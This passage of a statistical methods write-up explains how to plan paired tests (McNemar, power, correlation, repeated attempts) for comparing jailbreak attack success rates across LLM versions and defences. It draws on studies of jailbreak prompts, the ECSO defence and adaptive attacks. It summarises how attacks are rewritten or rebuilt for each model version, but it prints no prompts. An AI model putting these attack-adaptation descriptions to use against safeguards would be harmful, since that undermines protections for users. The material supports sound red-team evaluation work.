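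*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) calls the simple formula "McNemar-Connor". The name may confuse readers who check the formula's results against a statistics package, because Stata, for example, uses Connor's own formula instead.

The correlation affects power just as much when the suite is fixed. Stata's manual gives the example of surveying the same 100 people about two elections to detect a fall in one party's support from 53% to 42.9%. Power is 35% if the correlation between a person's two answers is 0.2, 51% if it is 0.5 and 87% if it is 0.8.

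The minimum detectable drop for a fixed suite also depends on the discordant share, the fraction of attacks on which the two versions disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) calculates the drop as 2.80 × √(discordant share/n), which leaves out the δ² term. With 200 attacks and a discordant share of 24%, this gives 9.7 points; including the δ² term would lower it to 9.5. With two separate samples of 200 attacks each, the minimum detectable drop from a 40% success rate is 13.1 points.

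The same suite can therefore detect smaller differences in some comparisons than in others. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared three ways of wording the instructions to models that sort scanned documents. On the same 1,001 documents, it could measure differences to within about ±1.2 points in some comparisons but only ±2.4 in others. If those are 95% margins, the discordant shares were about 4% and 15%.

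### The (1 − ρ) shortcut

When the two rates are close, the paired requirement is almost exactly the unpaired one multiplied by 1 − ρ. In the main case, this gives 353.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 176.6, while the full formula gives 177.0. A developer can use this shortcut to convert the output of an ordinary power calculator, provided they have interpreted that output correctly.

Kotawala describes the error of applying the 1 − ρ adjustment to the wrong formula. One standard formula based on Cohen's h divides the multiplier by h² but omits the factor of 2 needed to compare two samples. Multiplying its result by 1 − ρ gives about half the correct sample size. For rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 items instead of 1,028. In the main case at ρ = 0.5, it would give 89 attacks instead of 177, and power would be about 51%. A developer can check a calculator by entering 40% and 30%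 as two independent groups. It should return roughly 354 to 359 per group. If it returns 178, the factor of 2 is missing.

### Why the correlation has a maximum

A correlation of 1 would mean that every attack had the same outcome against both versions, and the two ASRs would then be equal. Any drop therefore rules it out. If only 30% of attacks succeed against the new version, at most 30% can succeed against both. The covariance is then at most 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18, and the correlation is at most 0.18/0.2245, or 0.80. When p2 is below p1, the general limit is:

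maximum ρ = √{p2(1 − p1)/[p1(1 − p2)]}

At this limit c is zero, meaning that every attack that works against the new version also worked against the old one. The only discordant attacks are those that stopped working, so the discordant share equals the drop and the requirement simplifies to 7.85 × (1 − δ)/δ. This formula doesn't depend on the starting rate. However similar the two versions are, detecting a 5-point drop takes at least 150 attacks, a 10-point drop at least 71 and a 20-point drop at least 32.

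Checking the limit also reveals impossible plans. A developer who assumed a correlation of 0.9 for the fall from 40% to 30% would calculate that they need 37 attacks, but that correlation implies a −2% share of breaks.

Some changes could come close to the limit. A filter that blocks certain requests and passes the rest to an unchanged model can only produce fixes, as long as the model always gives the same reply to the same request. But retraining a model can alter its response to any attack, so a developer has little reason to expect no breaks.

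The correlation ρ can also be negative, if attacks that work against one version tend to fail against the other. In the main case it can be as low as −0.53, which raises the requirement to 542 attacks. A suite that pools attacks tuned on the old version with attacks tuned on the new one might have a negative correlation if few of them transfer. For ordinary suites this seems unlikely, so the unpaired figure of 354 is a reasonable upper estimate when nothing is known about ρ. Connor also says that the requirement for independent samples is in many cases a conservative approximation for pairs.

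### Attacks and runs are separate savings

An unpaired comparison with 354 attacks per version needs 708 distinct attacks and 708 runs. Even if ρ is zero, using the same 354 attacks on both versions halves the number of attacks to write, but it still takes 708 runs. The number of runs falls only if the outcomes are correlated. At ρ = 0.5, the developer needs 177 attacks and 354 runs, which is a quarter of the original attacks and half the runs.

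If experts write each attack by hand, the budget probably depends mainly on the number of distinct attacks, so reducing that number matters more. If a program generates the attacks and people read every reply, reducing the number of runs matters more.

A developer who kept the old version's results attack by attack can run only the new version. At ρ = 0.5 that takes 177 runs, while an unpaired comparison needs 204 even with 1,000 old results on file. However, the old results may no longer describe how the old system behaves. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, success rates drifted by 0 to 10 points between collection periods. A drift of 10 points would be as large as the drop in the main case, and a paired analysis would count it as a difference between versions. Running both versions in the same period avoids this problem.

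### McNemar's test

The usual test for paired outcomes is the one that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If the two versions have the same true ASR, a discordant attack is equally likely to be a fix or a break, like the toss of a fair coin. The test measures how far the split between b and c departs from half and half:

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

This is the drop divided by its standard error, with δ set to zero because the null hypothesis is that there is no drop. In the example of 200 attacks, z is 20/√48, or 2.89, and the P value is 0.004. An unpaired test of the same rates would give a P value of 0.035.

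*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* concludes that the effective sample size of a paired comparison is b + c, not n. That is right for the P value but not for the size of the drop. With 20 fixes and 5 breaks, the P value is the same whether the suite has 50 attacks or 1,000, but the drop is 30 percentage points in the smaller suite and 1.5 in the larger. Adding attacks that always fail therefore shrinks the measured drop without changing the P value.

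Running the new version only on attacks that beat the old one uses fewer runs but makes the test invalid. None of these attacks can count as a break, so c is always zero. Any attack that works only some of the time can fail on the next attempt and count as a fix, even if the model has not changed.

The formula for z relies on the normal curve, which fits poorly when there are few discordant attacks. There are three common alternatives. The exact test's P value is twice the probability of getting the smaller of b and c, or fewer, heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The continuity-corrected test subtracts 1 from the absolute difference between b and c before dividing, which brings the normal result close to the exact one. The mid-p test subtracts the probability of getting exactly the smaller count of heads from the exact P value.

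The earlier borderline case, with 20 successes in 50 attacks against the old version and 11 in 50 against the new one, shows how much the pairing and the choice of test can matter. If the versions faced the same 50 attacks, the P value depends on how many of them succeeded against both:

| Test | 9 succeed against both (b = 11, c = 2) | 5 succeed against both (b = 15, c = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar, normal curve | 0.013 | 0.0495 |
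| Mid-p | 0.013 | 0.052 |
| Exact | 0.022 | 0.078 |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.027 | 0.081 |

When nine attacks succeed against both versions, the correlation is 0.45 and the drop is significant on every test. When only five do, the correlation is 0.06, the P values are similar to those for separate samples, and whether the drop is significant depends on the test. Tests can also disagree in large samples. Kotawala reports a comparison of two language models on 10,042 questions, with 295 discordant answers in one direction and 249 in the other. The P value is 0.049 with the normal approximation and 0.054 with the exact version of the test.

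### Choosing a version of the test

Textbooks traditionally recommend the exact test for small samples because its false alarm rate never exceeds the chosen level. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue against this advice. They calculated false alarm rates in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, at a nominal level of 5%. The exact test averaged 2.0% and the continuity-corrected test 1.9%. The normal version exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, with a maximum of 5.4%. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%, although no theorem guarantees that it never will.

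Fagerland and colleagues acknowledge that the averages exaggerate how conservative the tests are in ordinary use, because the scenarios cover all success rates evenly, including those near 0% and 100%. The ranking of the tests is more reliable than the averages themselves.

An overcautious test needs more attacks to reach the same power. To detect a difference of 25 points with 80% power, the normal test needed an average of 42 pairs across 15 combinations of settings, the mid-p test 43, the exact test 49 and the continuity-corrected test 50. For 15 points, the figures were about 103, 104, 113 and 114. Fagerland and colleagues warn against using these averages to plan a study, but the gaps between the tests were consistent. They recommend the mid-p test, accept the normal test if small violations of the 5% level are tolerable, and see no reason to use the other two in any situation.

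Kotawala's simulations suggest that the choice of test still matters with several hundred items. He simulated 1,500 comparisons in each of five scenarios with 500 items, setting the true difference in each scenario so that the simple formula gave 80% power. Median power was 79% for the normal test, the mid-p test and a paired bootstrap, which resamples items while keeping each item's two outcomes together. It was 76% for the exact and continuity-corrected tests. In each test's worst scenario, power was about 10 points below 80% for the exact and continuity-corrected tests, and 5 or 6 points below for the other three.

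Kotawala also tested the formula on real answers from language models. He took three pairs of models whose accuracy differed by 6 to 10 points, calculated the required number of questions, and drew 1,000 random samples of that size for each pair. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples. This supports the formula well for differences like the one in the main case, although the data came from general benchmarks, not attacks.

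The formula is less reliable near the maximum correlation, where few attacks are discordant. With the 71 attacks from the bottom row of the sample-size table, the developer expects about seven fixes and no breaks. With no breaks, the exact test needs at least six fixes for significance, which gives it about 73% power under the binomial distribution. The mid-p test needs at least five, for about 85% power, and the normal test at least four, for about 93%. With Connor's 77 attacks, the exact test's power rises to 79%.

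For other cases, software can calculate the exact test's power without a normal approximation. The manual for the statistics program SAS describes a method that calculates the power for each possible number of discordant pairs, then averages the results, weighting each by how likely that number is.

The mid-p test seems the best default for comparing versions, since it loses little power and kept to the 5% level in every scenario that Fagerland and colleagues tried. A developer who must guarantee the false alarm rate, perhaps for an outside auditor, can use the exact test and plan for more attacks.

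### What happens if the analysis ignores the pairing

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* describes an unpaired test on paired data as "both invalid and less powerful". The test is invalid because its standard error is wrong. When outcomes are positively correlated, the standard error is too large, which makes the test cautious. At ρ = 0.5, its false alarm rate is about 0.6% instead of 5%. With 177 shared attacks, its power to detect the fall from 40% to 30% is about 51%, so the developer loses most of the benefit of sharing attacks. If the correlation were negative, the unpaired test would produce too many false alarms.

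The mistake is hard to correct if the developer has kept only the two rates. Totals of 80 and 60 successes in 200 attacks could come from anywhere between 20 and 140 discordant attacks. Kotawala's checklist for reporting comparisons therefore includes the table of individual outcomes, with a 0 or 1 for each item and model.

### A fall from 52% to 28%

Zhang and colleagues ran the same 100 disguised harmful requests twice against Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a defence called ECSO, once as plain text and once with an irrelevant picture attached. ECSO has the model check whether its own reply is harmful and, if the model judges that it is, answer again without seeing the image. In their implementation, ECSO does nothing when a request has no image, so attaching the picture switched the defence on. The ASR was 52% without the picture and 28% with it (exact McNemar P = 3 × 10⁻⁶).

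The rates fix the difference between b and c at 24, and only one pair of counts with that difference matches the P value. If 26 requests succeeded only without the picture and 2 succeeded only with it, the exact test gives 3.0 × 10⁻⁶. Counts of 25 and 1 would give 8 × 10⁻⁷, and 27 and 3 would give 8 × 10⁻⁶. The counts of 26 and 2 are inferred from the P value, not quoted from the study. They imply a correlation of about 0.51.

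An unpaired test of the same two rates gives a P value of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, more than a hundred times larger than the paired test's. Either test would have detected this drop, but pairing reduces the number of requests needed when planning for a drop like it. With these rates and 28% of requests discordant, the simple formula gives 31 shared requests, compared with 62 per condition for separate samples.

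The study compares two conditions of a defence around one model, rather than two model versions. A tiny P value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the drop, but the drop does not show that the defence works, because the comparison was unfair. When ECSO had the model answer again, the test supplied the original harmful request in plain words instead of the disguised text an attacker would have sent. A defence in real use would not have the original request. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat these figures as measuring a flaw in how researchers evaluate such defences. In their largest case, with a different model, the drop shrank from 63 points to 3 when the defence received only what the attacker sent.

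The same experiment also shows that outcomes can be discordant even when nothing has changed. ECSO does nothing without an image, so its text-only run repeated an earlier run of the same requests with no defence. Between the two runs, 15 of the 100 verdicts changed and the ASR moved by 5 points, so 10 verdicts changed in one direction and 5 in the other. The exact P value for that split is 0.30, so the test would correctly have found no difference. But 15 discordant requests is more than half of the 28 inferred for the comparison with the picture. Such variation in the model's replies and the judge's verdicts raises the discordant share and lowers the correlation, even when two versions are equally vulnerable to every attack.

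## How much pairing saves in practice

Running the same attacks on both versions can cut the requirement for the main case from 354 attacks to as few as 71, but it saves almost nothing if the correlation ρ is low. The developer has to assume a value of ρ before seeing how the new version responds. Almost all the published evidence on ρ comes from capability tests, which score whether models answer questions correctly, and it may not carry over to attacks.

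### Correlations on capability tests

Kotawala took question-by-question results for five open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from a public leaderboard. With four tests, that gave him 40 comparisons between pairs of models. For each one he calculated how many questions a paired and an unpaired test would need to detect the observed difference. The paired requirement was a median of 2.15 times smaller. The savings closely follow 1/(1 − ρ), so each one implies a correlation, which can be applied to the fall from 40% to 30%:

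| Position among the 40 comparisons | Saving | Implied ρ | Attacks for the main case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest saving | 1.33 times | 0.25 | 266 |
| Lower quartile | 1.60 times | 0.38 | 221 |
| Median | 2.15 times | 0.53 | 165 |
| Upper quartile | 2.75 times | 0.64 | 129 |
| Largest saving | 5.39 times | 0.81 | impossible |

The last row is impossible because ρ cannot exceed 0.80 when the rates are 40% and 30%.

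Kotawala wrongly describes these figures as savings over "the unpaired Gaussian formula" of Miller. Miller's sample-size formula subtracts twice the covariance between the two models' scores, and he says that it assumes a paired analysis. The median of 2.15 is still a fair measure of what pairing saves over separate samples, but not of a saving over Miller's method.

The five models came from three developers, so most of the pairs were probably less alike than two versions of one model. Kotawala's second set of results shows how much this matters. He ranked the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions, and compared each model with the next one down. In four of the nine pairs, ρ was between 0.90 and 0.99, and the names of most of these models suggest they are closely related. In four others it was between 0.45 and 0.58, and in the last it was 0.75.

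However, a developer cannot assume a correlation of 0.90 for two closely related versions. Accuracy differed by less than 2 points in all four of the highly correlated pairs, and a drop from 40% to 30% is impossible with a correlation that high. The closest example of a before-and-after comparison is Llama-3-8B and its Instruct version, which was trained further to follow instructions. Their ρ was 0.74 on 1,172 questions from the ARC test. The Instruct version correctly answered 81 questions that the original missed and missed 63 that the original got right, so 144 results changed for a net gain of 18.

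*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models: on many tests, the variance of the paired difference is about the same as the variance of one model's score, p(1 − p). The difference between two independent scores with similar rates would have twice that variance, so the rule implies that ρ is about 0.5. In the main case, the rule gives 189 attacks if p is the old rate and 165 if p is the new one, compared with the 177 calculated earlier for ρ = 0.5.

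Wang explains the rule by assuming that both models have the same probability of answering a given question correctly. This probability varies by question and is usually close to 0 or 1. Under the distribution he uses, half of the variance in a model's scores comes from differences between questions and half from chance in its replies. The models share only the first half, so the correlation between their scores is 0.5. Wang expects more similar models to have less noise in their paired difference. He cautions that all his data come from tests of correctness.

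Miller assumes the same correlation in his worked example but gets a smaller saving because of an arithmetic error. Each model's scores have a variance of 1/12, so the unpaired variance is 1/6. Pairing should subtract 2 × 0.5 × 1/12, which leaves 1/12, half the unpaired variance. Miller gives 1/9, a reduction of only a third. He uses that figure to calculate that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions, but the corrected number is 727.

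### What is known about attacks

No published study seems to give attack-by-attack results for two successive versions of a model. Several give overall rates or scores, which show whether resistance improved but not how many attacks succeeded against one version and failed against the other. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that ASR generally fell in newer models. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) repeated its attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. After one update to GPT-3.5, all but one of the attack methods became less successful, and success rates then fluctuated slightly. The study suggests that further minor updates may have caused these fluctuations, but chance would also produce small fluctuations.

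Without direct evidence, a developer can reason from the kind of update. Some updates block a whole technique. *Do Anything Now* (2023) tested jailbreak prompts from online communities on three releases of GPT-3.5. Prompts from the major communities worked about equally well on the first two releases but lost their effect on the third. The third release refused even "what is the result of 1 + 1" when it was placed inside one of these prompts, so it was apparently reacting to the jailbreak prompt rather than to a harmful request. A safeguard like this produces many fixes and gives little reason to expect breaks. If it stopped 11% of attacks and newly let through 1%, ρ would be 0.76 and the developer would need 87 attacks.

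Retraining may make a model refuse some attacks it used to allow and allow some it used to refuse. *Robustness Over Time* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 v1106 resisted jailbreaks better than v0613 before it and v0125 after it. The later update presumably let in more attacks than it stopped. An update that lowers the overall success rate can also let in many attacks that the old version stopped. If retraining stopped 20% of attacks and let in 10%, the drop would still be 10 points, but ρ would be only 0.36 and the requirement would rise to 228.

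The correlation of 0.74 between Llama-3-8B and its Instruct version may be higher than we should expect for this second kind of update. Safety training acts directly on the decision to refuse, whereas instruction training only indirectly affects whether a model knows the answer to a science question. A small shift in the refusal threshold could change the outcome of every attack that was already close to it.

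The attack-by-attack counts closest to a comparison of two model versions come from tests of added defences. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) ran the same attacks on AI agents with and without a protective software layer. Across 1,050 pairs of runs, 385 attacks succeeded only without the defence and 11 (about 1% of the pairs) succeeded only with it.

Zhang and colleagues made ten comparisons like the fall from 52% to 28% described earlier, each with 100 requests. In one, no attack succeeded under either condition. For the other nine, the published rates and exact P values imply that breaks were again rare, with between 0 and 4 requests in each hundred succeeding only when the picture was attached to switch the defence on.

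The correlations in those nine comparisons were nevertheless low, from −0.11 to 0.51 with a median of about 0.19, because the drops were large (24 to 63 points) and a large drop limits how high ρ can be. A developer who reused a ρ of 0.19 for a 10-point drop would expect far too many breaks. It is safer to reuse the share of breaks. If 4% of attacks are breaks and the drop is 10 points, then 14% are fixes, ρ is 0.62 and the test needs 134 attacks. This figure is optimistic for a retrained model, which is more likely to produce breaks.

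When Zhang and colleagues repeated their requests on an unchanged model, 15 verdicts in 100 changed, which corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of about 0.70. Two different versions would probably have shown a lower correlation on those requests with one attempt per attack.

### Pairing by text or by goal

All these correlations come from tests that used identical text on both sides of the comparison. Many attack methods instead rewrite a request, split it into parts or adjust it after each reply until the target complies. If the developer runs such a method separately against each version, the texts differ and the two runs share only the goal. The developer can still pair the results by taking one difference in outcome per goal, but n is then the number of goals. If the method makes several attacks per goal, the developer can average each version's results for that goal before subtracting.

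Pairing by goal will usually save less than pairing by fixed attack, because the wording differs. If ρ fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the main case would need 266 goals, compared with 177 fixed attacks. A suite may well have hundreds of attacks but only a few dozen goals, so the number of goals can be a serious constraint.

Whether the attacks are fixed or rebuilt for each version also changes what the test measures. In *All in How You Ask for It* (2024), hand-written jailbreaks became less effective as GPT-3.5 was updated, while attacks rebuilt for each release kept an ASR above 80%. Fixed attacks test whether known jailbreaks still work, while rebuilt attacks test whether an attacker who adapts can still succeed. A developer can run both tests but should not compare fixed attacks on one version with rebuilt attacks on the other.

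### Planning when the correlation is uncertain

In the main case, each change of 0.10 in ρ changes the requirement by about 35 attacks. The table shows what happens if a developer assumes ρ = 0.5, runs 177 attacks and turns out to be wrong:

| True ρ | Attacks needed for 80% power | Power with 177 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 266 | 63% |
| 0.40 | 213 | 73% |
| 0.50 | 177 | 80% |
| 0.60 | 142 | 88% |
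| 0.75 | 89 | 98% |

Overestimating ρ by 0.10 is tolerable, but overestimating it by 0.25 leaves the test with more than a one-in-three chance of missing the drop. If extra attacks are easy to run, planning for ρ = 0.4 is a sensible precaution.

Kotawala tried a similar check on finished comparisons, raising and lowering each estimated ρ by 0.10. This changed whether the test was judged large enough in 3 of the 40 leaderboard comparisons and 2 of the 9 on MMLU-Pro. In all five cases, the models differed by 4 points or less.

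Earlier results can narrow the range, as Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) showed for the language benchmarks of the time in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They planned paired tests using the agreement rate, the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. The agreement rate is 1 minus the discordant share, so ρ = 0.5 in the main case corresponds to an agreement rate of 76.4%.

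If both models have been run on a separate set of validation questions, the agreement rate can be estimated from those results. For models on the leaderboard of the SQuAD 2.0 reading test, agreement rates on the validation and final questions had a correlation of 0.99. Without validation results, agreement can be predicted from past models, using the baseline model's accuracy and the expected improvement. On the GLUE benchmarks, this method explained 97% of the variation in agreement among ten strong models. The last resort is a default assumption from the statistical literature.

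A developer who has kept attack-by-attack results from several past releases can do the same, for example by counting the fixes and breaks between the last two. This works best if the next update is similar. Counts from a release that added a filter are of little use for planning a test of one that retrains the whole model.

Without such records, the developer can run a pilot on a random sample of attacks from the suite. Suppose 12 of 50 pilot attacks are discordant. The estimated share is then 24%, which implies that detecting a 10-point drop requires 181 attacks. However, the 95% Wilson interval for that share runs from 14% to 37%, so the requirement could be from 105 to 286 attacks. With 24 discordant attacks in a pilot of 100, the range would be 124 to 253. A small pilot can rule out a very bad guess, but it can't estimate ρ accurately to two digits.

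The pilot should supply only the discordant share. The drop in the formula should still be the smallest one worth detecting, because a pilot of this size measures the actual drop very poorly. Card and colleagues also warn against calculating power from the difference observed in a single experiment.

Building the pilot into the main test and re-estimating the required number of attacks midway is often more efficient. A developer who planned for 177 attacks could pause after 90 and have a program report only the total number of discordant attacks, without separating fixes from breaks. If the total is 30, the discordant share is 33% and the new requirement is 254 attacks. If the total is 13, the formula gives only 106, but the developer would do better to keep the original 177 because the estimate is rough.

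Looking at the total number of discordant attacks does not increase false alarms, because the even split that McNemar's test assumes holds however many there are, so the test remains valid on the full set of results. The total does not show which version is ahead, but the difference between the two ASRs would, so the program must not report both ASRs at this stage. A developer who extends the test only when the new version's result just misses significance will get too many false alarms.

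Some developers will want to check results as they come in and stop as soon as the direction of the change is clear. An anytime-valid test allows this by using a stricter threshold that stays valid however often they check. In Kotawala's simulations of two pairs of models, such a test needed on average 1.84 to 2.32 times as many questions as a test with a fixed sample size. In the main case at ρ = 0.5, that would mean roughly 330 to 410 attacks, which would cancel most or all of the saving from pairing.

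### Applying 1 − ρ to the right figure

Applying the 1 − ρ shortcut to 7.85/h² gives half the correct requirement, because that formula includes the variance of only one of the two measured rates. Kotawala reports that three widely used sources give 7.85/h² as the sample size for each of two groups: Jacob Cohen's 1988 textbook, the program G\*Power and the R package pwr. For rates of 65% and 60%, his table lists 736 per group for all three and 1,471 for the Python package statsmodels.

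That claim about the three sources is doubtful. The standard figure for two independent groups is about 1,470 per group, and an unpaired test with 736 per group would have only about 51% power. If the tools returned 736 for two groups, they would be wrong for ordinary unpaired studies too, yet Kotawala describes each result as "a defensible quantity". A sample of 736 is defensible for comparing one measured rate with a fixed, known value, so his table may have recorded the formula for that simpler problem. Anyone who mistakenly uses that one-sample formula for two groups will get half the required sample size per group, but his table is weak evidence that these tools cause the mistake. Kotawala does not claim to have found the error in published evaluations of language models.

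### How recent studies analyse shared prompts

Not all recent security studies use the pairing in their analysis. *EvoSafeHarness* used McNemar's exact test and called an unpaired test of its shared attacks "inappropriate". *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) compared models under the same prompt configuration with the Mann-Whitney test, which treats the two sets of scores as independent. McNemar's test would not have applied directly to its scores, which ran from 1 to 5. If the models received the same prompts, a test of the prompt-by-prompt differences, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, would have used the pairing.

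A paired test can overstate the sample size when the pairs are not independent. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) compared two designs for a healthcare assistant by running 20 attack scenarios on five models, which made 100 pairs for each type of attack. The paper notes that these pairs are not fully independent, because each scenario is repeated across the models. As a check, it also compared the number of models on which each scenario succeeded under the two designs, which leaves one pair per scenario.

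Discarding pairs can also hide an improvement. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) used McNemar's test to compare models on shared prompts, some of which triggered the models' content filters. One analysis took the filters into account, and another kept only the 637 of 1,377 prompts that every model completed. The second analysis can isolate the models' own behaviour. But a developer who used it to test an improved filter would discard the attacks that the new version stops, which should be counted as failed attacks.

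Studies of many models also have to correct for the number of comparisons. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten models that screen for harmful requests on the same 1,445 prompts. Ten models make 45 pairs, so he used McNemar's test with a significance threshold of 0.05/45, or about 0.001. By Kotawala's calculation, correcting for 45 comparisons multiplies the required sample by about 2.14, which almost exactly cancels the median saving from pairing. A developer who plans only one comparison, between an old and a new version, does not need this correction and keeps the whole saving.

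## Repeated attempts at the same attack

Language models usually generate each word partly at random, so an attack that fails on one attempt may succeed on the next. Each attack therefore has a success probability, x, and a version's true ASR is the average of x over all attacks. With one attempt per attack, randomness in the replies adds to the error in the measured ASR. Running each attack several times reduces this added error, which can greatly lower the number of attacks needed to compare two versions.

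### Variance within and between attacks

Suppose two versions both have an ASR of 40%. Every attack succeeds with probability 0.4 against the first version, while 40% of attacks always succeed against the second and the rest always fail. We can't tell these versions apart with one attempt per attack, because a single outcome has mean 0.4 and variance 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in both cases. We could tell them apart by repeating each attack. A second attempt gives as much information about the ASR as a new attack does against the first version, but it adds nothing against the second because the result is always the same.

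Most versions probably lie somewhere between these extremes. For an attack with success probability x, the outcome of one attempt has variance x(1 − x), and the average of this over all attacks is the within-attack variance. The between-attack variance measures how far the success probabilities themselves spread around the ASR. The two add up to the total:

p(1 − p) = variance of x + average of x(1 − x)

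This holds because the variance of x is the average of x² minus p², while the average of x(1 − x) is p minus the average of x². Adding the two cancels the x² terms and leaves p − p².

If a developer makes K attempts at each attack and averages the results, the within-attack variance is divided by K, while the between-attack variance stays the same. Miller works through a case in which the success probabilities of items (here, attacks) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the between-item variance is 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/6. Two attempts per item cut the variance of a measured rate by a third, four cut it by half, and six cut it by five-ninths. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. He recommends raising K until the within-item part is small compared with the between-item part.

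A developer can estimate how much of the variance is within attacks by running the old version twice on the same attacks. If an attack succeeds with probability x, its two outcomes differ with probability 2x(1 − x), so the within-attack variance is half the share of attacks whose outcome changed. When Zhang and colleagues reran 100 requests on an unchanged model, 15 verdicts changed, which gives a within-attack variance of about 0.075, or 30% of the total. This estimate includes any inconsistency in the judge as well as in the model.

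With more attempts, the between-attack variance can be estimated by taking the variance of the attacks' average scores and subtracting the estimated within-attack variance divided by K, the number of attempts per attack. Without the subtraction, the estimate is too high, because each average is still partly due to chance. In a check by Wang with five attempts per question, the uncorrected estimate for a paired comparison had a typical error of 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

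### The sample size with K attempts

In a paired comparison, the versions share the attacks but not the luck of each reply. Pairing can therefore cancel only between-attack variance. Miller's formula keeps the two parts separate:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ1²/K1 + σ2²/K2)/δ²

Here σ1² and σ2² are the within-attack variances for the old and new versions, K1 and K2 are the numbers of attempts per attack, and ω² is the variance across attacks of the change in success probability. ω² is zero if the new version lowers every attack's success probability by the same amount, and large if it stops some attacks completely and has no effect on others.

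For the fall from 40% to 30%, suppose half of each version's variance lies within attacks. The old version's 0.24 splits into 0.12 and 0.12, and the new version's 0.21 into 0.105 and 0.105. Suppose also that the attacks' success probabilities against the two versions have a correlation of 0.9. Then:

ω² = 0.12 + 0.105 − 2 × 0.9 × √(0.12 × 0.105) = 0.023

The two within-attack variances add up to 0.225, almost ten times as much, so repeated attempts help a great deal:

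| Attempts per attack on each version (K) | Attacks | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | 390 |
| 2 | 107 | 428 |
| 5 | 54 | 540 |
| 10 | 36 | 720 |
| 20 | 27 | 1,080 |

The requirement never falls below 19 attacks, however many attempts the developer makes.

The correlation of 0.9 is higher than the earlier values of ρ because it describes success probabilities, whereas ρ describes single outcomes and is lowered by luck in the replies. With half the variance within attacks, a correlation of 0.9 between success probabilities gives a ρ of 0.45. If that correlation were 0.75 instead, ρ would be about 0.37, and the requirement would be 222 attacks at K = 1 and 63 at K = 10. Plans with more attempts per attack depend more on the assumed correlation between success probabilities.

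Going from one attempt per attack to ten reduces the number of attacks needed by more than four-fifths but nearly doubles the number of runs. Which plan is cheaper depends on how the cost of writing an attack compares with the cost of running and judging it once. If writing an attack costs as much as r runs, total cost is lowest when K, the number of attempts per attack, is near √[r × (σ1² + σ2²)/(2ω²)]. In this example, the best K is about 10 if an attack costs as much as 20 runs, and about 2 if it costs as much as one run. Two attempts per attack are therefore worth considering even when a program writes the attacks cheaply.

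The number of attempts per attack can also differ between the two versions. If the developer has already made 20 attempts per attack against the old version and makes only one per attack against the new version, the comparison would require 106 attacks, compared with 195 if each version gets one attempt per attack. This assumes the old results still describe the old version.

The smallest plans in the table may be unreliable. With several attempts, each attack gives a difference between two averages instead of a pair of successes or failures, so McNemar's test does not apply. The developer can use a paired t-test, which divides the mean difference by its standard error, or a paired bootstrap, which resamples the attacks. Both work best with many attacks. Wang applies the normal approximation to more than 100 items, and 36 attacks is far fewer. The t-test's stricter threshold raises the required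 number by only about two attacks. A bigger problem arises if most attacks show no change and a few show a large one, because the result then depends on how many of those few are in the suite. A developer planning for a few dozen attacks should simulate the comparison first, or use more attacks and fewer attempts at each.

### What repeats gain on capability tests

Miller illustrates his formula with a test of 198 questions, assuming that success probabilities are uniformly distributed and have a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. He calculates that going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. But he made an arithmetic error earlier and used 1/9 for ω² instead of 1/12. With the correct value, the minimum falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, so repeated attempts help slightly more than he says.

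Ten attempts on each of 198 questions take 3,960 runs for the two models together. The same number of runs spread over 1,980 questions, with one attempt per model on each, would detect a difference of about 4.1 points. New items reduce both kinds of variance, while repeats reduce only one, so using more items is never worse for a given number of runs. Repeats make sense when good items are scarce or expensive, as hand-written attacks often are.

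The gain from repeated attempts depends on the size of the within-item variance, and Miller gives no data on that. Wang measured it for many pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, randomness in the answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of the standard error from the answers. (In the main example, the ratio is about a third.) For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on software problems, the ratio was about a sixth. Two successive versions of one model may be more like this software pair if the update was small.

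Wang also shows that pairing and averaging work better together than either does alone. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracy near 50% need to differ by about 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing removes most of the noise from the questions, and averaging then removes most of the remaining noise.

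Zhang and colleagues' rerun suggests that the within-attack share could be smaller for attacks, at 30% instead of half. With that share and the same correlation of 0.9, the main case needs 132 attacks at K = 1 and 36 at K = 10. Repeats then save fewer attacks, mainly because a single attempt is already more informative. One rerun of 100 requests, from a study of defences, is weak evidence for choosing between the two shares, and a developer's own rerun would be a better guide.

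### Turning the randomness down

Miller advises against setting the model's randomness, or temperature, to zero to avoid repeats, unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. At zero, each attack has nearly the same outcome every time. If success probabilities are evenly spread and the model chooses between two one-word answers, this setting turns every probability above one half into a certain success and every probability below it into a certain failure. The within-item variance disappears, but the between-item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is the same as with one random attempt, and repeats can no longer reduce it.

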